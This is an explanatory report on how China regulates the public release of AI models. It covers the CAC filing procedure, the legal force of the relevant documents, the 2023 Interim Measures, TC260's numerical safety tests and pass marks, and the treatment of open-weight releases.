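# China's approach to AI risk and state intervention in model release

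## Who decides, which documents bind, and what counts as release

China regulates artificial intelligence mainly at the point where a company offers it to the public. A firm that wants to offer its own generative model (software that produces text, images, audio or video) to people in mainland China must first complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. CAC officials test the model and can keep it offline until they are satisfied. The tracker Digital Policy Alert counted 796 services that had completed this filing by 28 February 2026. Another 481 applications had completed a lighter registration for products that run on a model someone else has already filed. The government also builds computing networks for AI, promotes its use across the economy and worries about falling behind the United States.

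China has no general AI law and no agency devoted to AI. Several bodies can delay or restrict a model, and each of their powers covers a particular act, such as launching an app or sending technology abroad. The documents they act under differ greatly in legal force. A statute and a committee's technical paper can look much alike in English translation, so it helps to know who wrote a text and what happens to a company that ignores it.

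### One word for safety and security

Chinese officials describe the dangers of AI with the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security" in English, so translators have to pick one. TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, used "Basic security requirements" in the English title it printed on the cover of *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), a set of tests for generative AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "Basic Safety Requirements" for the national standard that followed, in its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*.

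The Chinese term *anquan* covers the accidents and runaway systems that English readers may associate with "AI safety", the hackers and spies they may associate with "AI security", and political content. The policy analyst Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, writes that for most of the past five years the CAC focused on "content security", meaning that AI should not upset the existing controls on what people read and post online. Over roughly the last two years, the regulator and its subordinate bodies have added psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of AI agents. They have also begun to write about loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop it. A rule that requires an *anquan* assessment may therefore concern any of these dangers, and only the detailed tests under that rule show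 which.

Article 3 of China's main rule on generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), or Interim Measures, gives the official formula for weighing this broad goal against growth: 发展和安全并重. An unofficial English version, AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), translates it as "placing equal emphasis on development and security". The phrase is of little use as a legal test because it contains no threshold and no instruction for cases where the two goals conflict, so the balance depends on what the leadership wants at the time. Sheehan describes how Chinese leaders, who had spent 2020 to 2022 reining in their technology companies, reconsidered how much control to impose after ChatGPT appeared and the gap with the United States alarmed them.

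### Party, government and legislature

The Communist Party holds political power over AI. Its central commissions, committees of senior leaders that each steer one field of policy, rank above the ministries. The CAC is the office of one of them, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Xi Jinping used to chair that commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now does. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's July 2026 briefing *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. Given these Party ties, the CAC was always likely to view a chatbot first as a publisher.

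The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the major development plans, the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the 2025 "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy. It has left nearly all regulation to the bodies below it. The CAC drafts and enforces most of the binding AI rules. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes industrial uses of AI and co-signs the CAC's rules, and its research institutes do much of the technical work.

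The Ministry of Science and Technology carried out the 2017 plan. Since a reorganisation in 2023, it has served as the office of another Party commission, on science and technology, and has been less involved in domestic regulation. It still shares control of technology exports with the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). MOFCOM's own discretion is limited. The Asia Society briefing notes that higher-ranking bodies can intervene when a case involves strategic technology or national security.

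It is less clear who coordinates all this. According to Sheehan, the leadership gave the job to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, but never announced it. The public sign of this role is that the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key regulations since mid-2023. Legal 500's guide for lawyers, *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, instead assigns the "central coordinating role" to the CAC. Both may be right if the CAC coordinates enforcement and the NDRC coordinates policy. Sheehan acknowledges that outsiders cannot tell how well the NDRC does its part.

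TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, turns general duties into tests. The National People's Congress, the legislature, put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but had published no official draft when Legal 500 surveyed the field in 2026.

None of these bodies specialises in the dangers of the most capable models. The Asia Society briefing finds that many Chinese institutes have the skill to test models and many agencies have authority, but no organisation has both. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a rough counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is a network that does not evaluate models itself, though several of its members do. If a Chinese model showed a severe and unfamiliar risk tomorrow, the most readily available clearance procedure would be the CAC's, which was designed to review content.

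### Which documents bind

Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), statutes rank above the State Council's administrative regulations, which rank above local regulations and ministry rules, and a lower text may not contradict a higher one. The main statutes for AI are the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added Article 20, which commits the state to supporting AI innovation and to strengthening risk prevention and security supervision. According to Legal 500, the article contains no detailed duties for companies. It serves as a foundation for later rules.

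State Council regulations come next. Ministries cite one of these, the Telecommunications Regulations, as the basis for their own rules on websites. Departmental rules rank below State Council regulations and bind companies even though no legislature has voted on them. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains that the original Legislation Law allowed two categories of State Council agencies to issue such rules, and that lawmakers proposed adding others in 2023.

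The Interim Measures belong to this third tier. The CAC adopted them at an internal meeting in May 2023, six other agencies agreed, and they took effect that August. They are binding despite the word "interim", but their penalties reflect their modest rank. Article 21 refers regulators to higher-ranking statutes for most sanctions. Where those statutes don't provide a penalty, regulators may warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the fault, and they may suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

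Under the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国标准化法* (2017), the Standardization Law, everyone must follow mandatory standards, while the state only "encourages" the use of recommended ones. Nobody may sell or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard, according to a summary by China Justice Observer. Mandatory standards have the code GB on the cover, and recommended ones have GB/T. China's standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory. TC260 issued its 2024 test document as a "technical document", without even the status of a recommended national standard.

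Plans and opinions direct officials and may get a ministry to act faster than a statute would, but they create no duty that a regulator could enforce against a developer. Frameworks have the least legal force. The best known is the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version appeared in September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as a technical document that China's computer emergency response centre organised under CAC guidance. The framework is not binding, but Sheehan reports that TC260 now uses its list of risks as a plan for new standards, so a company that reads it gets some warning of later tests.

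A model's release can depend on a document without legal force. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment from any generative service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase that officials apply to practically every public chatbot. TC260's tests supply the details of the assessment, which the article leaves out. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the next steps. The provider submits its assessment report, blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts, some with the extra content filters switched on and some without. Provincial officials then test the model. If it fails, the company corrects its paperwork or adjusts the model and submits again. If it passes, the national CAC repeats the review and issues a filing number.

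Ignoring the recommended tests is not itself illegal, but a company that does so gets no filing number. Article 17 imposes the duty, and the standard sets out what it requires. In practice, the standard probably binds companies only on the parts that officials check. CSET's translators doubt that the stricter provisions of the later national standard can be enforced, because competition in the Chinese industry is fierce and companies replace models quickly.

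### Filing, registration and licence

In principle, a filing (*bei'an*, 备案) puts information on record, while a licence (*xuke*, 许可) permits something otherwise forbidden. Chinese practice blurs this distinction. Under the CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, filing is record-keeping, since a provider can file up to ten working days after launch. The Ministry of Information Industry's *非经营性互联网信息服务备案管理办法* (2005), on non-commercial websites, also uses the word *bei'an* but forbids anyone to operate without a filing.

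Scholars have disagreed about whether generative AI services need only be registered or in effect require a licence. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, quotes two of them. Angela Huyue Zhang relayed lawyers' observation that many firms only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices and needed no licence. Sheehan wrote that regulators treated registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until the model satisfied them. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had taken companies through the procedure between April and June 2024. The lawyers described several rounds of official testing and retraining before launch, which supports Sheehan's reading. The Guangzhou guide describes much the same sequence.

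The procedure still differs from a licence in that a company does not formally fail; it changes the model and tries again, sometimes for a long time. The government publishes only the successes, so outsiders cannot tell how many models it has held back, or why. The Interim Measures also distinguish filing from licensing, since Article 23 deals separately with "administrative permits" that other laws may require. "Approval in practice" seems a fair description of the filing.

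Application registration (*dengji*, 登记) is a lighter procedure for products that call a model somebody else has filed, according to the law firm Guantao's *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*. Local offices handle it, and in Guangzhou the applicant need not submit a security assessment report. Export control, by contrast, requires a licence in the strict sense, since an exporter needs MOFCOM's permission before restricted technology leaves the country.

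### What counts as release

Developers use "release" for several different acts, and Chinese law attaches different consequences to each.

| Act | Authority | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside a company or laboratory | None under the Interim Measures | No filing; ethics review for some AI work |
| Public app on the provider's own model | CAC, provincial then national | Generative AI filing before launch |
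| Public app that calls a filed model | Local CAC office | Application registration |
| Access for the mainland public through an API | CAC | Generative AI filing |
| Open-weight publication | None named in the Interim Measures | Filing by whoever runs the model as a public service |
| Deployment or licensing abroad | MOFCOM, with the science ministry, for listed technology | Registration or a licence before export; a ban for prohibited technology |

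Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it for its own research without a CAC filing. Trial measures on ethics review, in force since March 2026, may cover some of this work. They require internal ethics committees, and outside experts for certain high-risk activities, including highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings.

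It is unclear who counts as "the public". Under Article 22, a company is a provider if it offers its model through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model. But an API may be open to anyone who pays or serve a single corporate client, and industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials sometimes read the rule broadly enough to cover products for business customers only. Models that run on the user's own device are not exempt either. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, lists a July 2026 CAC notice that seven such services on mobile phones had completed filing.

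A public app can also face other gatekeepers, such as app stores. The lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023. The store told developers that they lacked permits to operate in China, including one from MIIT.

The Interim Measures do not mention open-weight release, the publication of a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it, and do not clearly cover it. They apply to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public", and parameters generate nothing until somebody runs them. On that reading, the duty falls on the company that turns the weights into a service. *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, a firm that sells help with Chinese app publishing, supports this reading by stating that full filing applies to models that a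 company has developed, fine-tuned or deployed independently. In practice, a developer that also runs a public chatbot on the same model will have to deal with the CAC anyway, but one that only posts weights might not.

Services offered only abroad do not need a CAC filing, because Article 2 covers services to the public in mainland China. Bit Wise suggested in 2024 that some companies might launch overseas first while they waited for a filing result at home. Such a launch can now be subject to export controls, including a requirement, in force since 16 October 2026, to register listed technology with MOFCOM before it leaves China. The CAC remains responsible for foreign services offered in China, and under Article 20 it can have them blocked by technical means if they break Chinese rules. Guantao cites a case from the first half of 2024 in which the CAC's local office in Chongqing ordered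 a small business to stop offering ChatGPT without an assessment.

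## 2017–2023: From growth plans to approval before public launch

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan, released on 20 July 2017, was mostly about growth. In it, the government conceded that China trailed the developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and set three deadlines for catching up and then taking the lead. DigiChina, now based at Stanford University, published the plan in English as *Full Translation* (2017).

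| Deadline | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules and security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws and regulations; ability to assess and control AI security |
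| 2030 | China is the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, norms and policies |

The plan's industrial targets include sums of money, but its targets for rules and security have only a date. The State Council called AI a "disruptive technology" that could change the structure of employment, violate privacy and unsettle international relations. One of the plan's six supporting measures was a system of security supervision, under which officials would study AI's effect on national security, build platforms for testing AI products and supervise algorithms from design to use. They were to focus on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. The plan's closest reference to loss of control is the phrase "robot alienation", which appears in a list of problems for countries to study together.

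The State Council also hoped that AI systems would "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help to maintain social stability. Public opinion was therefore part of Chinese AI policy from the start, but in 2017 the government saw AI as a way to monitor it and was not yet worried about what a chatbot might tell people.

The plan gave no agency the power to hold back a product, and one of its basic principles was to promote open-source sharing. Its 2025 target for security assessment turned out to be the part that mattered for model release. The CAC reached that target about two years early, at least in form, by adapting a procedure it had written for social media.

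### From chat rooms to chatbots

In November 2018, four years before ChatGPT, the CAC brought in regulations on the security assessment of online services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". This public-opinion trigger still determines which AI services need an assessment. Article 2 of the regulations, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short videos, live streams and similar services. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or could "incite the public to engage in specific activities".

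A chatbot does not fit the list well, because its users cannot communicate with each other through it. It fits the catch-all better, at least if millions of people ask the same model about the same protest. The regulations contain no minimum number of users and no measure of a system's abilities. The test can therefore cover a small, weak chatbot that is open to everyone, but not a far more capable system used only by a company's own engineers.

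The 2018 procedure required companies to assess themselves or hire someone to do it. A company had to submit a report before it launched such a service or introduced new technology that greatly changed the service's influence on opinion. It also had to carry out an assessment and report within 30 working days after a sharp rise in users, the spread of illegal content or a written order from officials.

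The CAC's 2018 assessment included moderation staffing, checks on users' real names, activity logs, the blocking of unlawful content and arrangements for helping the police and state security. It also covered "the risk of losing control over social mobilization", which referred to control over crowds.

Local internet regulators and police read the report and could order the company to repeat a poor assessment. They could also inspect its premises, and provincial offices could call in experts if they saw a major risk. If a company refused to do an assessment, officials could publish a warning about its service and place it under inspection. But the regulations did not require a company to wait for an answer before launching.

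The CAC and three other agencies applied the same trigger to algorithms in rules that took effect in March 2022. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that information control was a central goal of these rules, though they also limited price discrimination and protected workers scheduled by algorithms. Article 2, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), covers "generative or synthetic" algorithms as well as recommendation algorithms, so the rules already applied to text generators.

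Services that met the trigger condition had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithm, but they could file after launch. Article 25 gave officials little discretion. They had to accept a filing within 30 working days if the papers were complete, and explain any refusal if the papers were incomplete.

Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, took effect on 10 January 2023. The agencies had adopted them the previous November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The definition in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) specifically names question-and-answer dialogue. The rules repeated the duties to file and to assess new products, and extended the filing duty to "technical supporters", the companies that supply technology for somebody else's service. Officials who saw a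 serious information security risk could ask a provider to stop registering new users or suspend the service.

Article 13 of the deep synthesis rules requires app stores to check whether a deep synthesis service has completed its assessment and filing, and to refuse or remove it if it breaks the rules. This explains why a leading store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect. The store's message to developers, reproduced by the lawyers 解 and 赵, cites the deep synthesis rules.

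In June 2023 the CAC published its first list of deep synthesis filings. According to Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023), the 41 entries included Baidu's PLATO large model and a customer service algorithm from the delivery company Meituan. The inclusion of a customer service algorithm suggests that nearly all public products would count as having "public opinion attributes".

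### What the CAC softened between April and July 2023

In April 2023 the CAC published draft measures specifically for generative AI. Three months later, it and six other agencies issued the final version, the Interim Measures. The table compares the two texts using DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) and AGORA's English version.

| Subject | April draft | July Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Covers research, development and use of generative products (Art. 2) | Exempts work that is not offered to the mainland public (Art. 2) |
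| Accuracy of output | Output "shall be true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Providers take "effective measures" to improve accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities (Art. 7) |
| Security assessment | Submitted to the CAC before any service to the public (Art. 6) | Required of services that meet the public-opinion trigger, with no time stated (Art. 17) |
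| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity (Art. 9) | Providers sign a service agreement with registered users (Art. 9) |
| Profiling of users | Banned where it rests on their inputs and usage (Art. 11) | No express ban; providers may not collect unnecessary personal information (Art. 11) |
| Illegal output found after launch | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months (Art. 15) | Stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining (Art. 14) |
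| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty (Art. 20) | None of its own (Art. 21) |
| Services from abroad | No separate clause | The CAC can have them blocked (Art. 20) |

The change to the accuracy requirement made the rules possible to obey, because a company can prove that it took measures to reduce errors even though any language model sometimes gets facts wrong. The Carnegie Endowment had called the draft's demand for true and accurate data and output "a potentially insurmountable hurdle" for chatbots.

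The exemption for research may be a smaller concession than it seems in English. In DigiChina's translation, the draft measures would cover research as well as public services. The Chinese sentence can also mean that they would cover only people who develop or use generative AI to serve the public. On that reading, the July text mainly clarified the scope of the measures. This still mattered to laboratories, which no longer had to guess whether an internal experiment needed a security assessment.

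The CAC gave up very little on political content. Both versions require output to conform to "core socialist values" and forbid incitement to subvert the state or divide the country. The final text drops the draft's ban on content that might upset the "economic order", but adds a ban on content that harms the nation's image and a duty to report illegal output. In an academic study of the Interim Measures, Zou and Zhang single out the safety of information content as their particular concern. Some of the duties deleted from the draft remain in other rules. For example, the deep synthesis rules still require providers to verify users' real identities.

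Most of the changes that softened the draft therefore eased developers' technical and commercial problems. The CAC had published the draft alone, but the co-signers of the final version included the agencies for economic planning, science and industry, which want Chinese AI to grow. Their influence and the leadership's alarm at the gap with the United States would explain the pattern.

The edit that most affected release turned Article 6 of the draft into Article 17. Article 6 required companies to submit their assessment "before" serving the public and named the 2018 regulations as the procedure. Article 17 omits the word "before" and refers only to "relevant state provisions". A reader comparing the two texts in July 2023 could reasonably have concluded that the CAC had given up review before launch.

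The review became stricter. The 2018 regulations still required a report before a new service went online, and the vague reference to state provisions left the CAC free to design a new procedure. According to Bit Wise, some lawyers that summer called the new procedure "security assessment 2.0", because officials at first used the 2018 assessment for new technologies, which also involved the police. The CAC then took over enforcement alone. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice had started first and that formal law-making might follow later.

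### One chatbot and one app go through the procedure

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to offer a chatbot called Lychee to the public in China. It would normally begin with the older algorithm filing from 2022. The company registers on the CAC's website and, once officials have accepted its details, describes its algorithm there. The Guangzhou guide lists four documents for this stage: a signed commitment, a statement of how the company meets its algorithm security duties, a self-assessment report, and a text for publication that explains in general terms how the algorithm works and what it is for.

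Bit Wise's interviewees described this part as largely a formality. For some products it is the last step. Lychee is open to the public, so it must also go through the generative AI filing. Lawyers call the combination a "dual registration system". Sources differ on whether the company starts the second filing itself or waits for the CAC to ask. According to the Guangzhou guide, the company starts it by reporting to the provincial CAC office and collecting a form.

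The company then has to prepare documents explaining what Lychee does, where its training data came from and how it moderates content. It also prepares a service agreement, a privacy policy and a copy of the rules it gave the workers who labelled the training data. It compiles a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Its staff put the questions to Lychee, score the answers against numerical standards published by TC260, and write up the results in the security assessment report.

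Officials also want to use Lychee themselves, so the company gives them details of its API and two kinds of test account, one with its extra content filters and one without. Officials can ask the same question through both to see whether Lychee behaves well only because a filter deletes its worst answers.

The provincial office reads the papers and is supposed to test the model, at least in Guangdong, where the Guangzhou guide has provincial officials carry out a technical test. Some of Bit Wise's sources believed that provincial offices only pass documents on to Beijing. Lawyers also told Bit Wise that the CAC hires outside organisations for some testing, though they did not know which ones. No official account explains what the testers ask, but every insider Bit Wise consulted expected the questions to focus mainly on political and other content.

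If Lychee, with its filters off, gives a frank answer about a forbidden episode in Chinese history, the provincial office tells the company what to correct. The company's engineers train the model further and submit it again, perhaps several times. When the office is satisfied, it forwards the case to the national CAC, which reviews the documents and the technology again. A failure at this stage sets the company back further, because the guide requires it to repeat the filing. If Lychee passes, the CAC issues a filing number and adds the service to its public list, and the company displays the number in the app.

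A filing covers a service in a particular setting, so a company may have to file again if it later changes the service. In November 2026 the news outlet Yicai reported that Apple had completed a filing to extend its Apple Intelligence service in China to iPads and laptops. The headline appears beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Bit Wise also found signs that officials stay in touch with providers after launch, much as they do with social media platforms.

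Suppose a tutoring firm builds a homework app that sends pupils' questions to Lychee through the API and displays the replies. The firm has no model of its own, so it needs only an application registration from the provincial office. It can skip the security assessment report but must still submit the other documents on the guide's list, including keywords and test questions. It receives an "online number" instead of a filing number. The app must display this number and the name of the model it uses.

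The lighter procedure makes sense as long as the homework app only passes questions to a model that officials have already examined. If the firm fine-tunes its own version for schoolchildren, the app runs on a model that officials have not examined. Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial source, says "self-developed or re-developed" models need the full filing, and a fine-tuned model seems to count as re-developed.

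### Approvals, waiting times and missing refusals

The first approvals came at the end of August 2023, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. Baidu opened its chatbot ERNIE Bot to the general public on 31 August, and several other Chinese developers, including SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu, opened theirs at about the same time. In April 2024 the CAC began publishing a national list of completed filings.

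The list has grown quickly since then. It had 190 entries in August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) summarises the official count for the end of 2025. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the official total of 988 by 30 June 2026, and its *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives 124 more for July and August. The latest count is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November.

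| Date | Completed generative AI filings | Completed application registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first ten months of 2026, 497 services completed the full filing, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Registrations grew even faster, with 520 added compared with 330 in 2025, as more companies built products on other firms' models. The new filings for September and October included three services that run on mobile phones and one that offers "anthropomorphic interaction", meaning it imitates a person. These figures are running totals and do not show how many of the services still operate.

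It is hard to say how long a company waits. Officials in Beijing announced in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving applicants one-on-one guidance, as reported in GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing's figure matters because the city's filed models made up 30 percent of the national total in January, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

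Tech Jacks Solutions gives longer times of three to six months for a filing and two to three months for a registration. Neither source is neutral, because Beijing wants to attract companies and firms that sell advice have little reason to make a procedure sound easy. The two timelines may also start at different points, since a company can spend weeks preparing its documents before an official sees them. Even two months is longer than the 30 working days that the 2022 rules allow for an algorithm filing.

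There is no official figure for refusals. The best available substitute is a May 2024 estimate by the Chinese technology outlet 36kr, cited in Bit Wise, which counted 305 large models in China and found that about 45 percent had completed a filing. The other 55 percent is an upper limit on the share that officials were holding back at the time, and the true share could be far lower. Academic institutes had built 60 of the 305 models and may never have wanted to offer them to the public. Other developers may still have been in the queue, or may have sold only to businesses.

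### Is it a licence?

The CAC calls the procedure a filing, and it has a legal reason to avoid the word "licence". Under Articles 14 to 17 of the Administrative Licensing Law, only a statute, an act of the State Council or, in some cases, local legislation can create a new licence. The Interim Measures are departmental rules, which cannot create one, so if the CAC described its review as a licence, companies could question its power to require it.

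Calling the process a filing rather than a licence also affects a company's rights and gives officials more freedom. An agency handling a licence application has to decide within a legal time limit and, if it refuses, give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal. Under the filing system, a company whose model keeps failing the CAC's tests may never get a formal decision that it could challenge.

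The procedure works as a licence, and the best evidence is how it differs from the algorithm filing. Article 17 refers to the 2022 rules for its filing formalities, and under those rules officials check that the papers are complete. For a public chatbot they also test the product, and they withhold the filing number until its answers satisfy them. A company therefore needs official permission to launch, and may have to change its product to get it.

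Angela Huyue Zhang's more relaxed reading, that many firms merely register an assessment with a local office, describes part of the system. It fits the algorithm filing and nearly fits the 955 registered applications. But the procedure with more than 1,200 successes is still a licensing requirement, even if the CAC is willing to approve most kinds of chatbot.

A more serious doubt is how closely officials examine each model. The 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026 amount to more than two a day. Provincial offices share the work, but the national CAC is supposed to repeat the technical review for each service. As early as 2024, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving the thorough procedure for a smaller group of high-risk models. In August of that year, the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, promised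 to "optimize the filing process" and reduce companies' costs. With so many cases and pressure to be quick, officials probably give many models a fairly standard check. That may be enough to catch a chatbot that criticises the Party, but it seems less likely to reveal a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for.

### Open weights without a Chinese service

The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. If a laboratory in Hangzhou trains a powerful model, uploads the weights to a foreign website and offers no app or API in China, its duty to file depends on whether making the weights available for download counts as such a service.

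The argument that it does relies on Article 22, which defines a provider as someone who offers generative AI services "through programmable interfaces and other means". A download that people in China can access might be one of those other means. But the same article requires the provider to *use* the technology to provide a generative service, and the laboratory has only made it available for download.

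The April draft would have covered the laboratory more easily. Its Article 5 applied to providers who "support others to themselves generate text, images, audio", through APIs or other means, which fairly describes publishing weights. The final version dropped these words. The deletion favours the narrower reading, but only weakly, because the drafters may have been thinking only about business customers.

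The CAC could also use the deep synthesis rules. Article 19 requires technical supporters to file, and the rules define these to include any organisation that provides "technical support" for a deep synthesis service. If a company in Shanghai downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot on them, officials could argue that the laboratory in Hangzhou is its technical supporter, even if the two have never been in contact. This would stretch the ordinary meaning of support, and the laboratory would only have to complete the older algorithm filing, in which officials read documents and do not normally test the model.

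Uploading a model's weights without offering a public service in China probably does not require a generative AI filing. The Shanghai company would have to file its chatbot before opening it to the public, and so would a second company that ran the same weights. Officials would examine each company's chatbot, including its filters. They could keep both chatbots offline indefinitely, but anyone else could already have downloaded the model.

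## 2024–2025: The numerical test a model must pass

The company behind Lychee, the imaginary Guangzhou chatbot, has to meet the pass marks in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), a technical document dated 29 February 2024. TC260 released the first draft in October 2023, after ERNIE Bot and the other chatbots had opened to the public that August.

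The same pass marks reappear in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the State Administration for Market Regulation issued on 25 April 2025 and which took effect on 1 November. Companies that take the test, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard.

The company sets and marks this test itself before officials test the model themselves. Officials do not publish their own questions, so the TC260 numbers are the best public guide to what a model must achieve.

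### Thirty-one risks in five groups

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The list is the same in both documents, apart from small changes in wording. The company's question bank must include a minimum number of questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | 50 | 400 |
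| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, gender, age, health | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, counselling or critical infrastructure | 20 | 40 |

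These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three quarters of which concern core socialist values or discrimination. The bank needs at least 2,000 questions, and the company can choose how to distribute the rest.

The "core socialist values" group extends beyond politics to violence and pornography, which foreign developers also try to keep out of their models. Its more distinctively Chinese entries are broad, such as content that harms the national image and anything that undermines "social stability". Four of the five groups also end with a catch-all for other violations of the same kind. Each company has to write its own procedure for recognising each risk, so two companies could mark the same answer differently.

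### The pass marks

Suppose Lychee's engineers want to train it on posts from an online forum. They first check a random sample. They may not collect the posts if more than 5 percent of the content is unlawful or "unhealthy", meaning that it contains a risk from any group except the last. They check again after collection. A source can be an entire website, so the rule can exclude a site even if 94 percent of its content is harmless.

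If the forum passes, the engineers still have to filter the posts. Staff then read a sample of the filtered data, and software checks a much larger one. The 5 percent limit therefore applies to a source before filtering, and the 96 percent mark in the table applies to the data that remains afterward.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample of no fixed size | No more than 5% unlawful or unhealthy |
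| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

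The 90 percent rule applies to the model's raw output, so a filter that deletes bad answers before users see them does not improve the score. Staff mark one sample of answers by hand, software marks another, and both samples must reach 90 percent.

A chatbot that declined every question would get full marks on the questions it must refuse. It would probably do well under the 90 percent rule too, because a refusal seldom contains anything unlawful. The limit on wrongful refusals prevents a model from passing this way. The questions used to test that limit must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so Lychee cannot pass by avoiding politics and has to discuss the political system in terms that officials accept.

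The company also needs a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. It should update the library every week and the question banks every month.

### What a score of 90 percent means

Suppose Lychee gives acceptable answers 92 percent of the time, and its staff test it with 1,000 independent questions. On average, 920 answers will be acceptable. The standard deviation, which measures how much the result varies by chance, is √(1,000 × 0.92 × 0.08), or about 8.6 answers. The pass mark of 900 is more than two standard deviations below the average, so Lychee passes about 99 percent of the time.

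A model that gives acceptable answers 88 percent of the time averages 880 in a sample of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 10.3. It reaches the passing mark of 900 only about 3 percent of the time. A model with a true rate of exactly 90 percent has roughly even odds of passing. A sample of 1,000 is therefore large enough to separate models two points above the 90 percent threshold from models two points below it.

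The refusal tests are less precise because they use only 300 questions. A model that refuses 93 percent of forbidden questions, two percentage points below the requirement, would still pass about one time in ten.

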